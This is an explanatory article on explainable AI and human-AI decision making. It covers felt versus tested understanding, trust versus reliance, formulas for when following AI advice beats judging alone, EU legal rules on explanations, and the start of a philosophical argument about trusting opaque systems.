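# Felt understanding, trust and decision quality when people work with AI

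## What felt understanding, trust and decision quality mean

Many people now take advice from an AI system before making decisions such as whether to see a doctor, whom to hire or which student needs extra help. Developers often have the system give reasons for its advice, hoping that people who understand the system will know when to trust it and will decide better as a result. Computer scientists and psychologists study whether this happens, in a field called explainable AI or human-AI decision making. Their results are mixed. Explanations often make people trust a system more and feel that they understand it, but don't reliably improve their decisions.

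Some of the confusion comes from using the same word for different measures. "Trust" is a questionnaire score in one experiment and a count of accepted advice in the next, and "understanding" can mean a rating or a test result. A single case helps separate the terms.

### A photograph of a mole

Suppose a woman with no medical training finds a dark mole on her shoulder and photographs it with an app. The app classifies the mole as harmless. Below the answer, it shows her photograph with the area that most influenced the classification marked in red, and two sentences about the mole's even border. She has to decide whether to show the mole to a dermatologist.

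After reading the two sentences, she feels that she sees why the app gave this answer. This is felt understanding, a person's own sense, or rating, of how well they understand an AI system or its answer. Tested understanding is what she can show, for example by predicting the app's answer for the next mole or picking out a photograph that it would get wrong. People often overestimate how well they understand ordinary devices (psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth), so a high rating is weak evidence of a high test score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three ways of highlighting parts of an image, in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by people's ratings, their results on test tasks or automatic metrics. A developer who relied on the ratings alone could have picked the wrong method.

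Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the app when something is at stake, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, in this case following the app's advice. She might follow the advice despite distrusting the app because the nearest dermatologist has no appointments until spring, or trust the app but still see a dermatologist because her sister had a melanoma.

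How much people trust an AI is only weakly related to how often they follow its advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict which of 15 students would graduate and which would drop out. A simulated AI predicted each outcome and was wrong about four of the students. The correlation between participants' trust scores and how often they followed the AI was 0.25, so differences in trust account for only about 6 per cent of the differences in reliance. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but followed the advice just as often. One reason for the weak relationship is that people agree with an AI whenever they would have given the same answer themselves, which does not require trust.

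Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the advice.

| | The woman accepts the app's answer | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The app is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The app is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Two rates summarise this table over many cases. The agreement rate is the share of correct AI answers that a person accepts. The recovery rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the person replaces with the correct one. When there are three or more possible diagnoses, rejecting a wrong answer is not enough for recovery, since the person may choose another wrong one. Many studies report only the overall share of advice that people followed, which rises whether people accept more correct answers or more wrong ones.

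Two further terms, calibration and discrimination, describe how well trust fits the system. Calibration is how closely a level of trust or confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If the app is right about 90 per cent of moles, and the woman gives each of its answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, she is perfectly calibrated. But to know which tenth of the answers to reject, she also needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case. An accuracy figure on the app's first screen could give her calibration, so explanations presumably have to help with discrimination to add anything useful.

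### A good decision and a lucky outcome

Now suppose that one in a hundred of the moles the app classifies as harmless is a melanoma. A visit to the dermatologist takes an afternoon, and a missed melanoma can kill her. Going is therefore the better decision, even though 99 in a hundred such visits will turn out to have been unnecessary. If she stays at home and the mole is harmless, she has made a poor decision that turned out well.

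The table above does not capture this, because it counts her cautious visit as under-reliance whenever the app was right. Most experiments have the same limitation. They score decisions by whether they match a known correct answer, and they count a needless visit and a missed cancer as equal mistakes. They do remove most of the effect of luck by averaging over many people and cases. Some medical studies also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas that doctors catch and the share of harmless moles that they correctly clear. A doctor cannot score well on this measure by calling everything harmless. But it still gives the two kinds of mistake fixed weights, which may differ from the weights the patient would give them.

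To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare it with prediction-only support, meaning the same AI advice without the explanation. Comparing it with no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. A stricter standard is synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. In the student-support experiment, participants who gave a judgement before seeing the prediction were right 67 per cent of the time. Final decisions across the whole study were right 73 per cent of the time, the same as the AI alone. The advice seems to have helped people, but there was no synergy. Spillner and colleagues also withheld outcome feedback, so participants did not learn the correct answer after each decision. People often lack this feedback outside experiments too. If the woman stays at home, she may not find out for years, if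 ever, whether the app was right.

### Three things a person can understand

How the app works, where it fails, and why this particular answer might be right are different things to understand, and an explanation can help with one while leaving the others as they were. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put the distinction into mathematical form. Let X be a photograph. A function f gives its true diagnosis, f(X), and a function g gives the app's diagnosis, g(X). An error function z then marks the photographs that the app gets wrong:

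z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and z(X) = 0 otherwise.

The woman has a mental approximation of each of the three functions, and she understands a function to the extent that her approximation matches it. She knows how the app works if she has a good approximation of g, and where it fails if she has a good approximation of z. To see why the answer might be right, she needs some grasp of f, that is, of what distinguishes a dangerous mole from a harmless one.

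Researchers test g by asking people to predict the system's output on a new case, say how the output would change if an input changed, or name the most important input. For z, they check whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. For f, they score the final decisions. Chen and colleagues sorted 32 earlier papers using this scheme and knew of no quantitative behavioural measure that fell outside it. They excluded ratings, so the scheme doesn't cover felt understanding. They also point out that z and f are equivalent when there are only two possible answers and people can see the AI's answer, because anyone who knows that the app is wrong also knows the right diagnosis.

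Chen and colleagues' main result is a proof that, without assumptions about what people already know or believe about the task, explanations can improve understanding of g but not of f or z. They call this prior knowledge or belief human intuition, and it may be mistaken. Developers derive most explanations from g, the model itself, so the explanations carry information about g. Suppose the red patch on the photograph covers a stray hair next to the mole. The woman can conclude that something has gone wrong only because she already knows that hairs are not a symptom. Without such knowledge, she would learn only that the app responds to that part of the picture, not whether it should.

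The proof covers explanations computed from the model, so some written explanations fall outside it. For example, "melanomas often have uneven borders" is a claim about moles, and a reader who knew nothing about moles could learn from it. But that reader would have to trust the sentence or check it elsewhere, and anyone who can check it has some relevant knowledge.

### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds of explanation are common. Feature weights list the inputs that counted most towards an answer, such as the mole's diameter and the patient's age. A heatmap colours the regions of an image that contributed most. Similar examples are earlier cases with known answers that the system treats as close to the current one. A counterfactual describes a change in the input that would have led to a different answer. For example, the app would have classified the mole as suspicious if its border had been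 more ragged by a certain amount. Written reasons are sentences in ordinary language, which language models can now produce for almost any answer.

AI systems for diagnosing skin cancer usually explain their results with images. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 26 papers on diagnostic systems with explanations and found image-based explanations in 17 and text built on dermatologists' own concepts in eight. The most common technique was Grad-CAM, a type of heatmap. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* notes that some heatmaps change substantially when the image changes only slightly, and that Grad-CAM may colour a broad region instead of a precise structure. It warns against treating any such output as proof that a model is clinically reliable. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar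 (2026) describes a more basic limit through the case of a radiologist who receives an 87 per cent probability of cancer and a heatmap of a lung scan. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she can't answer, because the heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its answer, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. The two are independent. The sentences about the even border could be medically correct but unrelated to the calculation that produced "harmless". They would then raise the woman's felt understanding of the app while misinforming her about it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes the hope that written reasons can help doctors understand and verify the rationale for a suggested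 diagnosis. A doctor who checks a plausible but unfaithful reason against medical knowledge learns something about the diagnosis, but little about when the system will fail.

### From cockpits to explainable AI

Most of these ideas predate modern AI and come from research on automation in places such as aircraft cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying too much on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who remain. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argued that trust guides reliance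 but does not fully determine it, and that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not simply more trust. Over the same years, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine fails to flag.

The interest in explanation came from computer science. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that early AI systems worked by logical rules and could print a trace of their inference steps, but users did not find a summary of the inner workings a sufficient explanation. The neural networks that followed performed far better but offered no such trace. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, therefore launched a four-year programme in 2017 to build systems that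 users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage".

The programme's planners separated users' ratings of an explanation's clarity and usefulness from tests of the user's mental model, such as predicting what the system would do next. They also planned to compare the same system with and without its explanations. In their model, an explanation improves the user's mental model, a better mental model improves task performance, and appropriate trust is the final result.

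### The assumed chain and its weak links

People now commonly assume a simpler version, in which explanation leads to understanding, understanding to trust, and trust to better decisions, though each step can fail. This version moves trust from the end of the process to the middle and usually drops the word "appropriate".

An explanation may make people feel that they understand a system without improving their understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI's decisions and their ratings of trust. People whose felt understanding rose more tended to gain more trust, by about 0.68 of a point for each point of understanding. This is good evidence that felt understanding and trust rise together. But the same people gave both ratings, and the result would look the same whether or not anyone had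 become better at predicting the system or finding its faults.

Real understanding doesn't have to raise trust either. If the woman learned that the developers had trained the app almost entirely on photographs of skin much lighter than hers, she would understand it better and ought to trust it less. Researchers who count higher trust as success would record this as a failure. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that a user may also trust an AI more after seeing an explanation, even without understanding how the AI works.

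Trust may not change behaviour. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested an AI adviser with people who draw up hospital rosters. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, and those who found the system more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71). But they accepted no more of the advice with explanations than without, and were no more confident in their decisions. The study attributes this to the prototype, whose explanations were not salient or concise enough. That may be right, but the low correlation in the student-support experiment suggests that the gap between attitude and behaviour is not limited to one design.

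More reliance on AI can also fail to help. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants in one phase knew they had a crucial piece of information that the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw none of its reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a brief display of it, and 81.7 per cent when they saw a long one. The title refers to trust, but the experiment measured reliance, which rose even though participants had good reason to rely on the AI less.

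Explanations do sometimes improve decisions, though. In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported that explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised their trust and confidence compared with AI advice alone. A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 per cent with plain AI support to 82.7 per cent with explanations, although only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is at least consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof, because dermatologists, unlike the woman with the app, know a great deal about moles before they see the explanation.

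### What the law expects of explanations

European law relies on the chain at several points. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Article 86, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when someone uses a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, to make a decision that significantly affects them for the worse. Under the timetable the European Union amended in 2026, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 has formally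 been in force since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date in the amended timetable on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right may have little effect before then.

The courts have described in more detail what an explanation must be like. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the customer had a right to an explanation of how the assessment used their data, and that the main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The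 Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests something close to a counterfactual, in which people are told to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

These rules may give patients less than they expect. Ankolekar reads the AI Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out diagnostic software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The GDPR safeguards apply to decisions that a machine makes alone, and in a clinic a doctor normally makes the final decision. As Ankolekar observes, the human oversight that should protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. That oversight may also protect them less than it appears to if the doctor has deferred to the AI. Ankolekar proposes judging an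 explanation by whether patients can answer questions about the recommendation afterwards, which would make tested understanding the standard.

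## Formal models of when to follow advice

A patient who can answer every question about an AI's recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. How much her own judgement can add depends on how often the AI is right, how often she accepts its right answers and how often she corrects its wrong ones. Simple algebra relates these quantities and shows, without an experiment, that explanations cannot bring some of the benefits people hope for.

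### How accurate a person and an AI are together

Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases, and a person who uses it has an agreement rate a and a recovery rate r. A final decision can be correct because the AI was right and the person accepted its answer, which happens in p·a of all cases, or because the AI was wrong and the person found the correct answer, which happens in (1 − p)·r of them. Therefore:

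joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The AI alone would score p, so the person improves on it only if

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a).

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the person replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one.

Suppose an app is right about 80 of 100 moles, and a user accepts 90 per cent of its right answers. She changes the other eight to wrong ones, so to be more accurate than the app she must correct more than eight of its 20 errors, which means a recovery rate above 0.4. If the app improves to 95 right answers and she behaves as before, she changes 9.5 right answers to wrong ones on average but has only five errors to correct. Even if she corrected all five, she would be right 90.5 per cent of the time, so she would do better to accept every answer. With a recovery rate of 0.4, she would have to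 accept about 98 per cent of the right answers to match the app's accuracy.

Rearranging the inequality gives r/(1 − a) > p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a person has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as likely. People must therefore be more selective about overriding a more accurate AI, and an explanation that only makes them more willing to disagree will make decisions worse once the AI is accurate enough.

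### Conditions for synergy

Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person working alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) classify each decision by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. They prove that synergy occurs exactly when the final answer corrects a wrong AI answer more often than it replaces a right one with a wrong one, and the same is true relative to the person's first answer.

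The condition is simpler for people who never abandon an answer that the AI shares. They achieve synergy if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements where they keep their own answer, and their own answer was wrong in more than half of those where they switch to the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real for the spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions and simulated for the rest. The rates below are percentages calculated from the published counts.

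| Task | AI alone | Doctors alone | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Recovery rate needed to match the AI | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80 | 76 | 80 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70 | 59 | 83 | 29 | 40 | 66 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83 | 73 | 84 | 49 | 82 | 78 |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 81 | 78 | 90 | 39 | 42 | 80 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80 | 83 | 90 | 63 | 41 | 84 |
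| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 73 | 77 | 95 | 42 | 15 | 80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78 | 79 | 89 | 86 | 39 | 88 |

The small-bowel study closely matches the worked example above, and the doctors just missed the threshold. Doctors achieved synergy only on the last three tasks, where they were already at least as accurate as the AI. The largest gain came from a study with just 12 X-ray images, so it may not be typical.

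In all four failures, the doctors fell short of the AI mainly because they stuck to their own mistakes. The radiologists reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. In the other three failures, doctors kept at least 85 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong and accepted at most 41 per cent of its corrections. These counts fit poorly with Campagner and colleagues' description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Encouraging the doctors to question the AI more could have made their decisions worse.

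### Why calibrated trust is not enough

A person who knows how often an AI is right can still make both kinds of mistake if she follows it in only that share of cases. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If she follows the AI on a random 80 per cent of cases and gives the opposite answer on the rest, she accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and corrects 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if she had followed the AI every time.

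Her trust and her reliance both match the AI's accuracy exactly. She loses 12 percentage points because she overrides the AI at random, and its answers are right four times as often as they are wrong. If she used her own judgement on that random fifth of cases instead of contradicting the AI, and was right in 65 per cent of those, she would score 77 per cent, which is still worse than following the AI throughout.

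A person who knows only their own and the AI's overall accuracy does best by always following whichever of the two is more accurate. Similarly, Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that rules for combining a person's and an AI's answers cannot in general produce synergy if they use only overall accuracy. To do better, the person needs some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

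An AI can help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones by attaching a confidence score to each. The usual measure of this discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate right and wrong answers perfectly. An app that classifies 80 per cent of moles correctly and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. An app that reports 60 per cent for every right answer and 50 per cent for every wrong one is badly calibrated but has an AUC of 1, and a user who noticed the pattern could reject every wrong answer.

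The second app's fault is also much easier to fix. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, while improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

### What discrimination is worth

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It marks 30 of the 100 answers as unsure, and 15 of those are right. Of the other 70, 65 are right. A person who would be right 60 per cent of the time on any of these cases should accept the 70 and use her own judgement on the 30. She then gets 65 + 18 = 83 right, three more than the AI, although she is much less accurate than it is on her own. In the formula, her agreement rate is 0.925 and her recovery rate is 0.45, so she is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, which is above the required four.

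Li and Steyvers generalise this calculation to continuous confidence scores. An ideal user has a switch point, the level of AI confidence at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as she is. Below it she uses her own answer, and above it the AI's. Let c be her own accuracy, u the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and w the share of its wrong answers that do. Then:

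a = (1 − u) + c·u and r = c·w

Better discrimination makes u smaller or w larger. To calculate u and w, Li and Steyvers assume that the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves (after a logit transformation) with centres d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then u = Φ(s) and w = Φ(s + d), where

s = (logit c − logit p)/d − d/2.

When a person is right 55 per cent of the time and an AI 66 per cent, their best possible joint accuracy is 66 per cent if the AI's AUC is 0.5 and about 82 per cent if it is 0.99. An AI that is right only 55 per cent of the time but has an AUC of 0.99 allows about 77 per cent, so it can be a better adviser than the more accurate AI. If the person is only guessing, the more accurate AI is the better adviser, because she should then follow the AI whatever its confidence.

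Li and Steyvers tested the predictions with 110 people, who watched short animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Their answers were right 55 per cent of the time before advice. Four groups had an AI that was right 66 per cent of the time, with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. Their final accuracies were 67, 69, 73 and 78 per cent, respectively. A fifth group, whose AI was right only 55 per cent of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, also reached 78 per cent.

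That is a large effect for a single number shown without any explanation. But participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how reliable the AI's confidence was. Someone using an app to check a mole does not get this feedback, and might ignore a reliable confidence score or trust an unreliable one.

### Metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists call this kind of discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well confidence separates one's own right answers from wrong ones. They distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a general tendency to be over- or underconfident. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, a perspective article in *PNAS Nexus*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI should report its sensitivity as well as its answers, so that people know how seriously to take its confidence. They suggest showing sensitivity on a display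 like a thermometer, or giving people five to ten minutes of practice with one AI whose confidence is informative and another whose confidence is not.

Lee and colleagues base their argument on a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs of people made difficult visual judgements. Pairs who could tell each other how confident they were outperformed their better member, provided the two were similarly skilled. When one was much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member. Lee and colleagues have no data of their own on AI, and they leave open whether a sensitivity score would help people more than a plain accuracy figure. They also treat trust and good decisions as separate outcomes, since a person may trust an AI to the right degree and still combine its advice badly with their own opinion.

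One common measure of sensitivity is meta-d′, which is zero when confidence carries no information about accuracy. It tends to be higher on easier tasks, so researchers often divide it by d′, a measure of the person's performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the information behind the answer.

The person's own metacognitive sensitivity also matters, because knowing when to override the AI requires comparing its chance of being right with one's own. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers paired 20 versions of an image classifier with people who had labelled the same images, and used a statistical rule to choose the more trustworthy answer for each image. Higher sensitivity in the human raised joint accuracy about as much as higher sensitivity in the AI. People may have little of it, though. In *Examining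 human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), average sensitivity (meta-d′) was 0.13 among participants who received AI guidance and 0.09 among those who received human guidance. Both values are barely above zero, perhaps partly because the task was hard.

In these models, trusting advice is different from discriminating between right and wrong advice. *AI-supported clinical decision-making* simulates a doctor who, when disagreeing with the AI, adopts its advice with a probability that depends on baseline trust multiplied by the AI's confidence. The AI's confidence averages 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. At those averages, a doctor with a baseline trust of 0.9 adopts about 96 per cent of right recommendations and 21 per cent of wrong ones. With a baseline of 0.3, the figures are 17 and 4 per cent. More trust raises both rates, and they differ only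 because the AI is more confident when it is right. High trust does well in the simulation because the assumed confidence score separates right from wrong recommendations almost perfectly. If confidence were uninformative, a doctor with the same trust would adopt right and wrong advice equally often.

### The decision to check

So far, the person has had to judge each answer from what is already in front of her. Often she can also check it, for instance by looking up a source, redoing a calculation or asking a colleague. Checking takes effort, so whether she does it depends on what she expects to gain. If e is the chance that the answer is wrong, c the chance that a check would catch the error and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, then

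value of a check = e·c·L.

With a 10 per cent chance of error, a 60 per cent chance of catching it and a loss of 100 if it is missed, a check reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. A check that takes time and effort valued at 3 is therefore worth making.

Suppose the AI adds a fluent explanation, and the person feels that she understands why the answer is right. Her estimate of the chance of error falls to 2 per cent, but the AI is no more accurate than before. The check now seems to be worth only 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2, so she skips it and loses 3 on average each time. She would skip it at any estimate below 5 per cent. In this model, she weighs costs and benefits correctly, but her feeling of understanding has given her a false belief about the chance of error.

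Explanations can also affect the other terms. One that points to the exact line of a contract on which an answer depends makes checking easier and errors more likely to be caught. If it raised the chance of catching an error to 90 per cent, the check would be worth 9. But someone who still believed the chance of error was 2 per cent would value the check at only 1.8, and would skip it unless the effort of checking fell below that. A lower estimate of error is justified if the explanation separates right answers from wrong ones. Explanations are dangerous when they lower the estimate equally for both. Later experiments have directly varied the effort of checking.

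The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check sometimes leads the person to reject a right answer, its value falls by the probability of that error times the loss it causes. This correction matters more as the AI improves.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. They add that people may accept an answer by default when they lack the time or attention to verify it. On this account, over-reliance is usually unintentional, and telling people to be careful would do little if they already believe they are being as careful as the case warrants.

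### An ideal decision-maker as a benchmark

Researchers want to know whether people who do badly with AI advice follow it too often or in the wrong cases. They can't tell by counting how often people accept wrong advice, partly because accepting it is sometimes a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker. It defines reliance as the probability that someone adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own, because agreement doesn't show whether the person followed the AI. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Its score is the benchmark, the best anyone could expect. The baseline is the score from always choosing the answer of whichever party, the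 person or the AI, is more accurate overall. The difference between benchmark and baseline is the most that working together can add.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases of a task with two possible answers. Given the details of each case, the AI is 90 per cent likely to be right in 50 of them and 30 per cent likely to be right in the other 50. Always siding with the AI gives 45 + 15 = 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in the first 50 cases and with the person, who is 70 per cent likely to be right, in the other 50. This gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions.

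Suppose a real person sides with the AI 60 times, in 40 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second. She gets 64 right, 16 fewer than the benchmark. Guo and colleagues compare her with an ideal decision-maker who must also side with the AI exactly 60 times. The ideal decision-maker would follow it in all 50 cases of the first kind and 10 of the second, and get 76 right. The real person therefore lost four of the 16 decisions by following the AI too often (reliance loss), and advice to trust it less would address only those four. She lost the other 12 by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

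Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with AI systems from 2021 or earlier. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggested over-reliance as the reason. The participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss relative to that ideal came from following it in the wrong cases, not from following it too often. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgement, so no explanation could have produced much synergy.

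In more recent data, people sometimes follow AI too little. In the 2025 endoscopy study of bleeding risk (see the table above), the AI was right in 68 per cent of disagreements, but doctors sided with it in only 30 per cent.

An ideal decision-maker already knows everything that can be worked out from the case and the AI's answer, so an explanation calculated from the same information cannot improve her choice or raise the benchmark. It can only help real people get closer to the benchmark, by drawing their attention to something they had missed or misjudged. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' proof. Written reasons that bring in new facts about the task are again an exception.

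The benchmark is hard to apply when every case is different, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like a given one. Treating the outcomes in the sample as if they had been predictable makes the ideal decision-maker look too good. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. The method does not apply directly to numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value between their own answer and the AI's. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether a person misjudged the AI or herself.

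### Common measures of reliance

Most experiments use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's answer. This differs from the agreement rate, which counts only right answers. Eight also reported the switch fraction, how often people change their initial answer after seeing the AI's.

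Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 20 two-option questions, and the AI is right on ten of them. One person switches to the AI's answer on only those ten and gets all 20 right. The other switches only on the remaining ten and gets all 20 wrong, yet both have a switch fraction of 50 per cent.

For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

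weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Someone who first values a house at £200,000, sees an AI valuation of £300,000 and settles on £250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The change improves the estimate if the house is worth £260,000 and worsens it if the house is worth £190,000. An average weight can also mislead, because it is the same whether half the group ignore the advice and half adopt it completely or everybody moves halfway. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, so the measure leaves out cases in which the advice confirmed what people thought, even if it made them more confident.

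Separate rates for right and wrong advice are more informative. Thirteen of the studies reported a rate of over-reliance, and eight a rate of under-reliance. But we can't combine these rates into joint accuracy unless we know how accurate the AI is. Suppose an explanation raises the agreement rate from 0.85 to 0.90 and lowers the recovery rate from 0.50 to 0.40. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, joint accuracy rises from 78 to 80 per cent. With one that is right 60 per cent of the time, it falls from 71 to 70 per cent. An experimenter who includes many wrong answers, to have enough to study, could therefore find that an explanation lowers joint accuracy when the same change in behaviour would raise it with a more accurate AI.

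These rates also count people as relying on the AI when they had already reached the same answer by themselves. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that avoid this by using only cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer. The radiologists reading knee scans scored 16 per cent on relative AI reliance and 91 per cent on relative self-reliance, so they seldom changed their answers in these cases. For the doctors diagnosing colorectal lesions, the figures were 77 and 64 per cent. But the two measures miss cases where advice leads someone to a correct answer that neither the person nor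 the AI had given. In the colorectal study, there were 245 decisions in which both the doctor and the AI were wrong at first and the doctor ended up right.

All measures of switching require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. Outside experiments, people often see the AI's answer first. Asking people to answer first may change how they behave. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who had to commit to a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

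## Whether trust can be justified without understanding

The calculations so far assume that someone knows how often the AI is right. The woman with the mole doesn't know this first-hand, and she couldn't find out by looking inside the app. Philosophers disagree about whether she could still have good reason to trust it.

### The argument from opacity

The case against her trust has four steps:

1. A person is justified in trusting a system only if she has good reason to think it reliable.
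2. Only an understanding of how the system works can give her such a reason.
3. Lay people cannot understand how opaque AI systems work.
4. Therefore, lay people cannot be justified in trusting opaque AI systems.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, define "opaque" more precisely, building on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. They treat a computation as a very long argument, which is opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step, and essentially opaque if no human being could do so with limited time and memory. They had computer simulations in mind, but the definition also fits a neural network that classifies photographs through millions of multiplications. The argument that opacity rules out justified trust then applies to more people than many of its supporters would want, because the app is also opaque to its own engineers and to every dermatologist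 who uses it.

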